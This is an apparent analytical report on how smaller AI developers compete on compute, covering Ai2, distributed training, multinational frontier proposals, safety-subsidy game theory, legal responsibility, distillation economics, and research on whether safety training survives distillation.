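In August 2025 Ai2 won $152 million to build open models for science, with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. This was a very large sum for academic AI, but spread over five years it comes to about $30 million a year. That equals OpenAI's computing budget in 2017 and is roughly a fifth of what MiniMax spent on R&D computing in the year to September 2025.

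Ai2's main funding was changing at the same time. Allen's company and then his estate had funded the institute through annual grants. The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the fund prefers applied AI to costly frontier research and is moving from annual funding to grants for specific proposals. A team that needs years of steady funding to train each new generation of models would find it hard to plan around such grants.

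In March 2026 Microsoft hired three of Ai2's leading researchers for its Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own frontier models. They were Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive; Hanna Hajishirzi, who led both Olmo and the $152 million project; and Ranjay Krishna, who led work on models that handle images. *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟* (陳), a Chinese-language news report, claims that Microsoft also hired the chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and that almost the entire core team left. That last claim may be exaggerated, but these were the people in charge. By August, Farhadi was leading the Microsoft team (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*).

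陳 reports that Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, said a non-profit can hardly compete on charitable money when companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A foundation with $3.1 billion that spends 5% of it each year has $155 million for all its causes, about what MiniMax alone spent on R&D compute. The fund could have kept Olmo going for years, but it couldn't have paid for Ai2 to reach the frontier.

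The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, promised to continue the work with the NSF and Nvidia, and Ai2 has kept publishing. At a conference in October 2026, it presented several newer language models and Asta, a set of tools for scientists. On November 30, Ai2 began a week of fully open releases with five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which *Introducing Olmicro* describes as a way to study how models learn on modest compute. The next day, it released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

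Other new work is more applied. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 is also adapting Olmo to study brain cells and Alzheimer's disease, according to its job notice *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*.

This research is useful, and the small models may well help safety researchers. But none of these releases is close to the frontier, and the largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest Olmo 3.

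A government with strategic reasons to pay can fund large, fully open models. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models with their training data, code and intermediate versions. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and the release is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. So full openness doesn't itself limit a developer to small models, but it does depend on a funder that wants large models and doesn't need to sell them.

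### Training on scattered hardware

Another way to share the cost is to train one model on chips in many places. This is normally impractical because the chips have to combine their results after every step, which is a small adjustment of the model's parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes each, the chips would need to send 40 gigabytes per step, which takes more than five minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

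In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. The sites average their changes, and all of them start again from the same updated model. If the copies drift too far apart before they are averaged, the result is worse than ordinary training would have produced, which limits how long the sites can train separately.

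Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips across three continents. It finished the model in November 2024. The sites communicated about every 100 steps and compressed each number from four bytes to one. Together, these measures cut the traffic by a factor of about 400.

A larger run, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training, and a blockchain system tracked contributions. Its developers called it the largest run of its kind at the time. It took about 5×10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

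The table lists the costs of several shared models, calculated in the same way as for Apertus. One is BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers built in 2022 on a French public supercomputer.

| Model | Who supplied the compute | Who ran the project | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Several companies and individuals | Prime Intellect | 6×10²² | $0.1 million |
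| BLOOM | The French state | Volunteer working groups, led by Hugging Face | 4×10²³ | $0.9 million |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who joined | The start-up behind the protocol | 5×10²³ | $1 million |
| Olmo 3, largest version | Ai2 and its funders | Ai2 | 1×10²⁴ | $2.5 million |
| Apertus, larger version | The Swiss state | Two universities and the computing centre | 6×10²⁴ | $14 million |
| Grok 4, for comparison | xAI | xAI | 5×10²⁶ | $1.1 billion |

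Scattered training gives developers access to chips that would otherwise sit idle, or that are too few in any one place. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, so somebody still has to own or rent the chips. It seems to suit reinforcement learning better than the first stage of training, because much of reinforcement learning is producing trial answers, which machines can do separately. Prime Intellect used scattered hardware in this way for its second model. For its third, it improved an open-weight model from Z.ai on 512 chips in a single cluster, which suggests that even a company built around scattered training uses one cluster when it can get one.

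### Could mid-sized economies build a frontier model together?

The most ambitious proposal is the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. Its roughly 30 contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They want "bridge powers" to develop frontier models together. These are countries with good researchers and some compute, but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. Without such cooperation, they argue, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese systems or avoid them and fall behind.

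The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. In the dataset behind these shares, the G7 countries other than the US had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the US. (The dataset leaves out many clusters, so the shares are more reliable than the totals.)

The blueprint projects what the leading projects will cost by extending past growth, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters:

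| Year | Leading training run | Leading compute cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues list the Jupiter supercomputer, another supercomputer planned in France for 2026, and five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They value the EU's commitments at over €20 billion, so in theory Europe can afford one of 2028's leading clusters.

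The money would be spread over five sites, though, and the frontier is moving quickly. If the chips in the gigafactories are five times as fast as an H100 and run at a quarter of peak speed, one site could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and all five could do about 5×10²⁷. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a frontier run in 2027 will take about 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP. The five sites together could do about 40% of that if they could train one model across long distances and had no other users.

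The table's figures also cover only single runs and clusters, as the blueprint notes. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending, a $6.6 billion run implies total R&D compute spending of roughly $26 billion to $66 billion. Split between ten countries, each would pay $2.6 billion to $6.6 billion. Rich countries could afford this, but it is a different kind of commitment from building a supercomputer. At Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the run alone would cost about $21 billion in 2028.

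Abecassis and colleagues concede much of this. They say pooled capacity is likely to be enough for frontier models in the next few years, but that "significantly more investments are probably required to keep up with the moving frontier". They don't think the partnership can or should match American spending in the short term. Instead, it would rely on new methods and on making models reliable enough for industries that can't tolerate errors. That could work, but finding better algorithms than the leading laboratories do is much less certain than buying chips.

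They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or now working in, countries other than the US and China, and hope the partnership could "call home" many of them. But the count includes anyone who was born elsewhere, even someone who has spent 20 years in California. Citations also favour people whose famous work is years old. Ai2's leading researchers joined Microsoft despite Ai2's public mission and a $152 million project. A partnership would need to offer top researchers comparable compute as well as good salaries.

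### When does a compute subsidy make AI safer?

A government might fund a small developer because it seems more careful than its rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled this choice with game theory in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and found that such a subsidy can raise the risk of a disaster.

In the model, developers race to build an advanced AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. These produce

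$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so $s = 9$ means a 90% chance of safety. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the compute is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly its returns diminish. The most important number is $\theta$, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everybody suffers if there is one.

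Suppose compute gets cheaper for everyone and a developer responds by doubling its spending on both safety and performance. Its safety odds change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ are all 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to 10.7 to 1. If $\theta$ is 2 instead, they worsen to 6.4 to 1, because the extra performance lowers the odds more than the extra safety work raises them. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a safe outcome less likely exactly when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

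Subsidising only one developer also changes how its rivals behave. If the subsidy is big enough, they can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can stop racing and spend heavily on safety. The probability of a safe outcome then approaches 100%. But a small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because it speeds up the race without ending it.

Whether to subsidise the more careful developer depends on what "careful" means. It may mean that the developer believes safety takes a lot of work, while its rival thinks it is easy. In that case, subsidising the careful developer is always better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two beliefs differ enough. If the beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the rival can do more good. Subsidising the careful developer is also not always better when any developer can cause a disaster, not just the winner.

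The careful developer may instead be careful only because it expects greater losses from a disaster. In that case, subsidising the careless one often improves safety more. A careless developer that falls behind cuts its safety spending to catch up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for this. If the careless developer gets the subsidy, it is under less pressure, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to keep up. This result depends on the exact parameters, and at high values of $\theta$ the safest choice can be to subsidise nobody.

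These results come from a numerical solver run at many test points and are not proofs. The model also has a fixed prize, and no developers enter or leave the race.

A subsidy to a smaller developer would have to be enormous to end the race, far larger than the amounts that Schwarz, the NSF and the Swiss universities have provided. The more realistic worry is that modest help adds competitive pressure. With $\beta = 0.5$, a developer with 2% of the leader's compute has 14% of its performance, if both split their compute the same way. Doubling the smaller developer's compute raises this to 20% and cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 83%. This small change would push the leader towards spending more on performance.

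The model leaves out the best argument for funding careful small developers, which is that they can publish what they learn. In the model, safety work protects only the developer that does it. If a non-profit finds a better way to detect deception and everyone adopts it, the whole industry becomes safer, including the leader. A funder could also make the subsidy conditional on a certain level of safety, which Jensen and colleagues suggest studying. Judging by their model, such a condition matters more than choosing a developer with a reputation for being careful.

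### Who is responsible for a shared model?

European law holds the provider responsible, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For Nemotron 4 that would be Nvidia, even though Mistral and others helped to build it. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a coalition member that later adapts the model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Most post-training uses much less.

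American law is less clear about partnerships. If four independent partners each supply a quarter of the compute for a training run slightly above California's threshold, none of them has used enough to count as a frontier developer. But the definition also covers a person who initiates the training, so the project's coordinator would probably have a frontier developer's duties. If the coordinator is a new organisation with no revenue, it would be exempt from nearly all the safety requirements, however rich its members are, unless one of them controls it.

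Earlier consortia mostly handled safety through documents. The volunteers behind BLOOM wrote a licence that prohibits certain uses, such as giving medical advice, but they had no practical way to enforce it once someone had downloaded the model. The Apertus team published the paperwork for the EU's AI Act. It also offers a filter that removes personal data from the model's answers, and advises users to download a new version of the filter every six months. Both teams took responsibility for what they published, but left responsibility for its use to the people who run it.

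This was reasonable for models below the European threshold, because better ones were already available. A shared frontier model would need stronger arrangements, starting with security, because the weights could be stolen from any partner that holds a copy. If each of ten sites had a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across the project would be nearly 10%. Open training across scattered sites is riskier still, since every site that trains a full copy can keep it.

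The partners also have to agree on who can stop a release. The blueprint proposes oversight by member states and independence for the project's managers, but lets the founding members choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Abecassis and colleagues see it as an advantage that states with different interests would find it hard to keep a model from others, but this is a problem when the model is dangerous. If every member has to approve a release, the most cautious government can block it, but if any member with a copy can release the model, the least cautious one can do so without the others' agreement.

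## How far can efficiency and copying make up for less compute?

A developer that can't buy or share enough compute can still try to get more out of what it has. It can invent better training methods, reproduce methods that richer laboratories found, or use distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that these three approaches probably can't make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, though distillation may shrink the gap severalfold.

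### Which savings close a gap?

A better method helps a smaller developer catch up only if its richer rivals gain less from it. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute. If a method multiplies what the smaller developer gets from its compute by $a$, and what the leader gets by $b$, then

$$\text{effective gap} = 10 \times \frac{b}{a}$$

If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. If only the smaller developer does, it falls to 3.3.

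Smaller developers also invent new methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, found a way to cut the memory a model needs while generating text, and developed a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less compute. A company short of compute also has more reason than a leading developer to try an unproven method, because a failed attempt costs far more on the leader's larger training run.

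But finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, also save a larger share of compute on bigger runs. The leaders also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI therefore suspects that invention favours the leaders.

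Reproducing other people's methods looks more promising. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories had their own within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took an estimated 4×10²⁴ FLOP. o1 took perhaps ten times as much, though that figure is a guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to Google DeepMind's protein-shape predictor, AlphaFold 2, within seven months and with little public information. The team's model scored 80.3% on one accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute.

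Even a developer that learns a method immediately needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so they still need to experiment despite copying. The leaders also read the papers and study the open models that smaller developers publish.

Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor substitute for model quality, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much copying helps in AI. Copying probably favours followers somewhat, since a leader has less to learn from a company behind it, but the advantage would have to be enormous to cancel a tenfold gap in compute.

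### What distillation transfers

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_x p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_{\text{student}}(x)}$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token $x$. A developer that rents access to a rival's model usually sees only the finished text, so it trains the student on that text instead. People now use "distillation" for both.

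The second kind is very cheap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rules for running and training a model, the largest student cost about

$$2(37\times10^{9})(4\times10^{9}) + 6(32\times10^{9})(4\times10^{9}) \approx 1.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

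Even if the student went over the examples three times, this is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train R1. (It leaves out the cost of building Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already paid.)

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
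| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still gets 86% of its teacher's score on MATH. On GPQA it scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the student's GPQA score, and at least a hundred times as much to match its MATH score. Quoting only the MATH result therefore makes distillation look far more powerful than it is.

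Broader comparisons suggest more modest savings. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation, because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse at recalling facts. Because one comparison is in tokens and the other in parameters, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of severalfold savings.

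Distillation helps followers more than leaders because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation alone can't put a follower ahead, and the leader can limit access to its model, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos for four months. A distilled model may also do well on tests that resemble its training examples and worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of tasks, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which the smaller developer still has to build and pay for.

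Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. It alleges that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the R1 example. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $1 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

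### How fast do followers catch up?

Catch-up efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at recognising images had halved every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that it halved about every eight months for language models, a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the factor was about four. If the guess about o1's compute is right, DeepSeek achieved a tenfold saving in a few months.

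The estimates differ partly because the 2020 and 2024 studies each track steady progress at one kind of task over many years, while R1 copied a single large breakthrough soon after it appeared. The choice of test also matters, as the gap between MATH and GPQA shows. So does whether savings are measured in compute or money. Because AI chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a 2.8-fold fall in compute becomes a roughly 4.2-fold fall in cost.

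Researchers have also measured the lag directly, by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated it at about a year, with results from 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. An October 2025 estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, put the average at about three months. The methods differ, so the two figures don't show that the lag shrank. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag on its index as "constant-ish". The lag is also only a rough guide to how far behind smaller developers are, since some open-weight models come from large companies such as Alibaba and Meta.

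A simple calculation connects the compute gap to the lag. Suppose both sides' training compute grows $g$ times a year and both need $e$ times less of it each year for the same result. A follower with an effective gap of $G$ then reaches the leader's current level after

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (g \times e)}$$

With $g = 5$ and $e = 2.8$, a tenfold gap means a lag of about ten months. If distillation cuts the gap to 3.3, the lag falls to five or six months. MiniMax's R&D compute was about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's, which by itself would mean a lag of 16 months. These estimates are rough, but they help explain how a company with a few per cent of a leader's budget can be only a year or so behind.

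### What Arcee AI got for $20 million

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with about 30 staff, used to adapt other developers' models for its customers. In 2025 it decided to train its own from scratch. It had $30 million in the bank at the time, according to Dina (2026) in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*.

Its largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts" that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Training therefore takes much less compute, which depends on the parameters in use. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Mint reports that the run lasted 33 days. By the usual rule, it took about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifth of what the larger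 Apertus model needed.

The run used 1.6 million chip-hours. At a guessed price of $4 an hour for such new chips, it cost $6.5 million. Arcee also trained two smaller models on 512 older chips for about 30 and 45 days, which adds roughly $1.8 million at $2 an hour. On these assumptions, the pre-training runs took about 40% of the $20 million budget, even though the budget also covered salaries and data. That share is well above the 10% to 23% of R&D compute that Denain and Wu estimated for final runs at larger companies, which suggests that Arcee skipped many experiments.

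Arcee could skip some work because others had already done it. In an interview for Interconnects' *arcee ai goes all in on open models*, Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, said the team spent about two months choosing a design from published research. It picked Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, partly because Moonshot had already used it for a large model. The design of the model's experts (the sub-networks that each process part of the input) followed DeepSeek's.

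The team had little room for mistakes. In the first few attempts at Trinity Large, the model began sending far more tokens to some experts than to others, and it stopped improving. Small fixes helped only for a while, so the team made six changes at once, and the next run worked. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time to test which changes mattered. A richer laboratory would probably have run those tests and could use the results in its next model.

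Trinity Large roughly matched the base version of GLM-4.5, which Z.ai had released about six months earlier. After pre-training, Arcee first released a preview with light further training and later a reasoning version. The table compares these two releases with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for the reasoning version and Opus come from The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

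| Test | Trinity preview | Trinity reasoning version | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 24.4 | 96.3 | not given |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.3 | 76.3 | 89.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.3 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | not given | 91.9 | 93.3 |

Arcee designed the reasoning version for agent tasks. It nearly matches Opus on PinchBench but trails it by 13 points on GPQA. The rise on AIME also shows how much work a developer still has to do after pre-training.

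Arcee's $20 million figure includes more of the costs than most headline prices do. Interconnects quotes Arcee as saying that it covers compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. It doesn't include the cost of the published research Arcee used, or of building the stronger models that wrote some of its training examples. The Decoder gives the same price for the reasoning version, but Arcee gave the figure when it released the preview, so the later training probably cost extra.

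Reports also disagree about how much of its money Arcee bet. Dina gives 65% to 70% of its capital, and The Decoder gives about half of its venture funding. Both are roughly right, since the $20 million Arcee bet was two-thirds of the $30 million it had in the bank and 40% of the $50 million it had raised in total. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in September 2026. If the last attempt at Trinity Large had also failed, Arcee might not have been able to pay for another, and few people would have heard of the company.

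### Does safety training survive distillation?

Leading laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but experiments mostly show that a student model trained on those models' outputs learns their skills more reliably than it learns to refuse such requests.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested several of the students distilled from R1 on five sets of requests and used another model to judge whether the answers were safe. Simple distillation of reasoning led to a "systematic degradation of safety alignment", whether or not the model reasoned before answering. DeepSeek had trained these students only on examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the result shows the effect of distillation without later training to restore safety.

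Other tests give a more mixed picture. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary models trained to follow instructions:

| Measure | Ordinary models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers to harmless prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers to harmless prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Private data leaked, easier test | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private data leaked, harder test | 96.5% | 49.7% |

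The distilled models were much better at protecting private data but twice as likely to repeat stereotypes. They also declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, although they should usually have said they didn't know. A developer that tested only privacy would conclude that distillation had made its model safer.

One possible reason a student model can lose its teacher's safety behavior is that the teacher's answers show how to do a task but rarely show what the teacher would refuse to do. *DART* (2026) trained a student to judge when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not its safety behavior, and the researchers hypothesize that distillation passes on explicit knowledge but loses unstated limits. After they added a stage to find and repair harmful answers, the model was more accurate than the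 original (69% against 39%) and less toxic.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers a related explanation. In a student model distilled from R1, the decision to refuse depended heavily on how the reasoning began. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually. The student may have learned to imitate deliberation without deliberating. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that distillation is the cause. If it is, safety researchers who study cheap distilled models may reach conclusions that don't apply to other models.

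Developers can also distill safety on purpose, by training a student model on a teacher model's reasoning about safety rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety varied with the teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability, so choosing the most capable teacher isn't enough. Very small teachers also made larger students less useful in general.

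Repairing a student model's safety can have side effects. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training an R1 student on another model's examples raised its safety score by 25.3%, but every such pairing of student and teacher made the student worse at reasoning. Training the student on examples it wrote itself, after an instruction to refuse, left its reasoning intact. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests. Students based on four different models learned its safety behaviour without learning to refuse the harmless requests.

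These results suggest that a small company could restore much of the lost safety, but it would have to test the repaired model carefully. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small R1 student. Both responded safely to every harmful request stated directly. They were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful purpose from information spread through a long text, a weakness that a test using only direct requests would have missed.

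### Do the savings pay for safety?

Suppose a developer with $100 million for compute becomes three times as efficient. It can spend about $33 million on the model it had planned, and could put some of the remaining $67 million into safety. Or it can spend the full $100 million on a model that would otherwise have cost $300 million. Its safety spending would then stay at $25 million under the illustrative safety budget, though the stronger model may need more testing.

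Competition favours the second choice, because customers can tell whether a model is better much more easily than whether it is safer. The public information about Arcee fits this. Sirovatka and colleagues say that most of the time on the cluster went to pre-training, which left only a fairly light post-training phase. Their evaluation section covers knowledge, maths, coding, reasoning and speed but not safety, though Arcee may have run safety tests without publishing them. According to Mint, Arcee plans to use its new funding for larger and more capable models.

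Arcee could hardly have paid for a full safety programme, since the $20 million in fixed costs equals its entire budget for four models. Even the $8 million assumed for a developer with weaker models would have taken 40% of that budget. Efficiency lowers the cost of training but not these fixed costs, so they become a larger share of the total.

Efficient training can also keep a model from falling under Europe's safety duties, unless the Commission designates it individually. By the estimates above, o1 is about four times over the European compute threshold and R1 is well under it, although R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Trinity Large used about an eighth of the threshold. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic training data, but even if the model that wrote them used 100 billion parameters per token, including that compute would bring Trinity Large's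 total to less than a third of the threshold.

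## What does a developer gain and lose by specialising?

A developer that can't match the leaders at everything can specialise. It can focus on a market, such as banks or governments that want to run AI on their own machines, or on a domain, such as code, a science or a single language. It can also modify somebody else's open-weight model instead of training one from scratch.

Companies often combine these approaches. France's Mistral AI sells general models to customers who want private deployments, and Cursor built its coding models on a Chinese model. In 2026 both moved towards large general models, which is some evidence that a narrow position may not last long.

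### What each choice costs

Specialising in one market saves little on training, because a bank, for example, wants a model that is good at most of what other customers want. LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Base)* lists Mistral's December 2025 model as trained from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. If the run lasted 90 days, which is a guess, it used about 6.5 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour.

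A narrow scientific project can be much cheaper than a general research programme. Ai2's climate tool, for example, has about $6.8 million in funding from Google, including cloud credits.

Modifying a model can cost almost nothing or a great deal. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, takes about 4×10²⁰ FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, and costs roughly $900. Cursor did far more training to make its Composer 2 model. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base had taken.

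That base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 17 trillion tokens, as Arcee did with Trinity Large, training the base took 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $7 million, and Cursor's own training cost about $22 million.

| Approach | Example | Approximate cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frontier programme | OpenAI in 2024 | $5 billion | R&D compute |
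| General model for particular customers | Mistral Large 3 | $13 million | Final run, if it took 90 days |
| One scientific domain | Ai2's climate tool | $6.8 million | Grant and cloud credits |
| Heavy modification for one domain | Composer 2 | $22 million | Cursor's added training, if the base used 17 trillion tokens |
| Light modification | A 70-billion-parameter model | $900 | Training on a billion tokens |

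Starting from Kimi therefore saved Cursor only a quarter of the compute in the finished model. It probably saved more on research. By the ratios that Denain and Wu found, a developer spends roughly $30 million to $75 million on R&D compute for a $7 million final run, which Cursor didn't have to pay.

Specialising saves less on safety than on training. A coding model built on a general one presumably keeps much of the base model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, so its developer can't assume that testing for coding dangers is enough. Coding is also a poor specialism for a developer hoping to avoid dangerous capabilities, because the skills needed to fix software are close to those needed to attack it.

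### Mistral's return to scale

Mistral's Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them per token, according to *Mistral Large 3* (Mistral AI, 2025). Mistral published the weights under a licence that lets customers run the model wherever they like. It also sells fine-tuning and what it calls "enterprise-grade training" to customers who want their own version.

Private deployment suits customers with sensitive data, but it leaves them to monitor the model themselves, even if they have no one who knows how. When a hospital runs Mistral's weights on its own servers, Mistral doesn't see the requests, so it can't spot misuse. It also can't force an update.

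Mistral has also been buying its own compute. It borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips near Paris and made a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In August, Mistral announced more compute and a service that runs models within a customer's region, presenting both as a way for Europe to control its own AI.

If a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, the Paris site is equivalent to 34,500 H100s, or 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute. Running at a quarter of peak speed, the whole site could do about 7×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if Mistral stopped using those chips to serve customers. That would be more than ten times the estimate for Large 3 and about a seventh of the estimate for Grok 4.

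In October 2026 Mistral retired Large 3 and directed customers to Large 4, so its largest model had lasted 11 months.

As far as an outsider can tell, the private deployments paid for only part of this. Mistral borrowed the $830 million for the Paris chips and will have to repay it from future contracts. Lenders like customers who sign for several years, as governments and large companies do, and Mistral would probably have found it harder to borrow against chatbot subscriptions that anyone can cancel. In that sense, specialising by market helped it grow.

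Mistral's bet on being a European supplier is a reasonable way to finance large general models, but it has not removed the need to train them. Customers who want a European supplier still compare its models with American and Chinese ones, and they can download several of the Chinese ones for free. Aleph Alpha, which had a similar market, gave up training frontier models and ended up as the junior partner in its merger with Cohere. Mistral kept training and now has to fund a new large model every year or so.

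### What Cursor gained from narrowness

Cursor began by paying to use other companies' models in its code editor. Its annualised revenue rose from $65 million in November 2024 to $200 million in April 2025, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. But two of its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also sell competing coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Having its own model would make Cursor less dependent on them.

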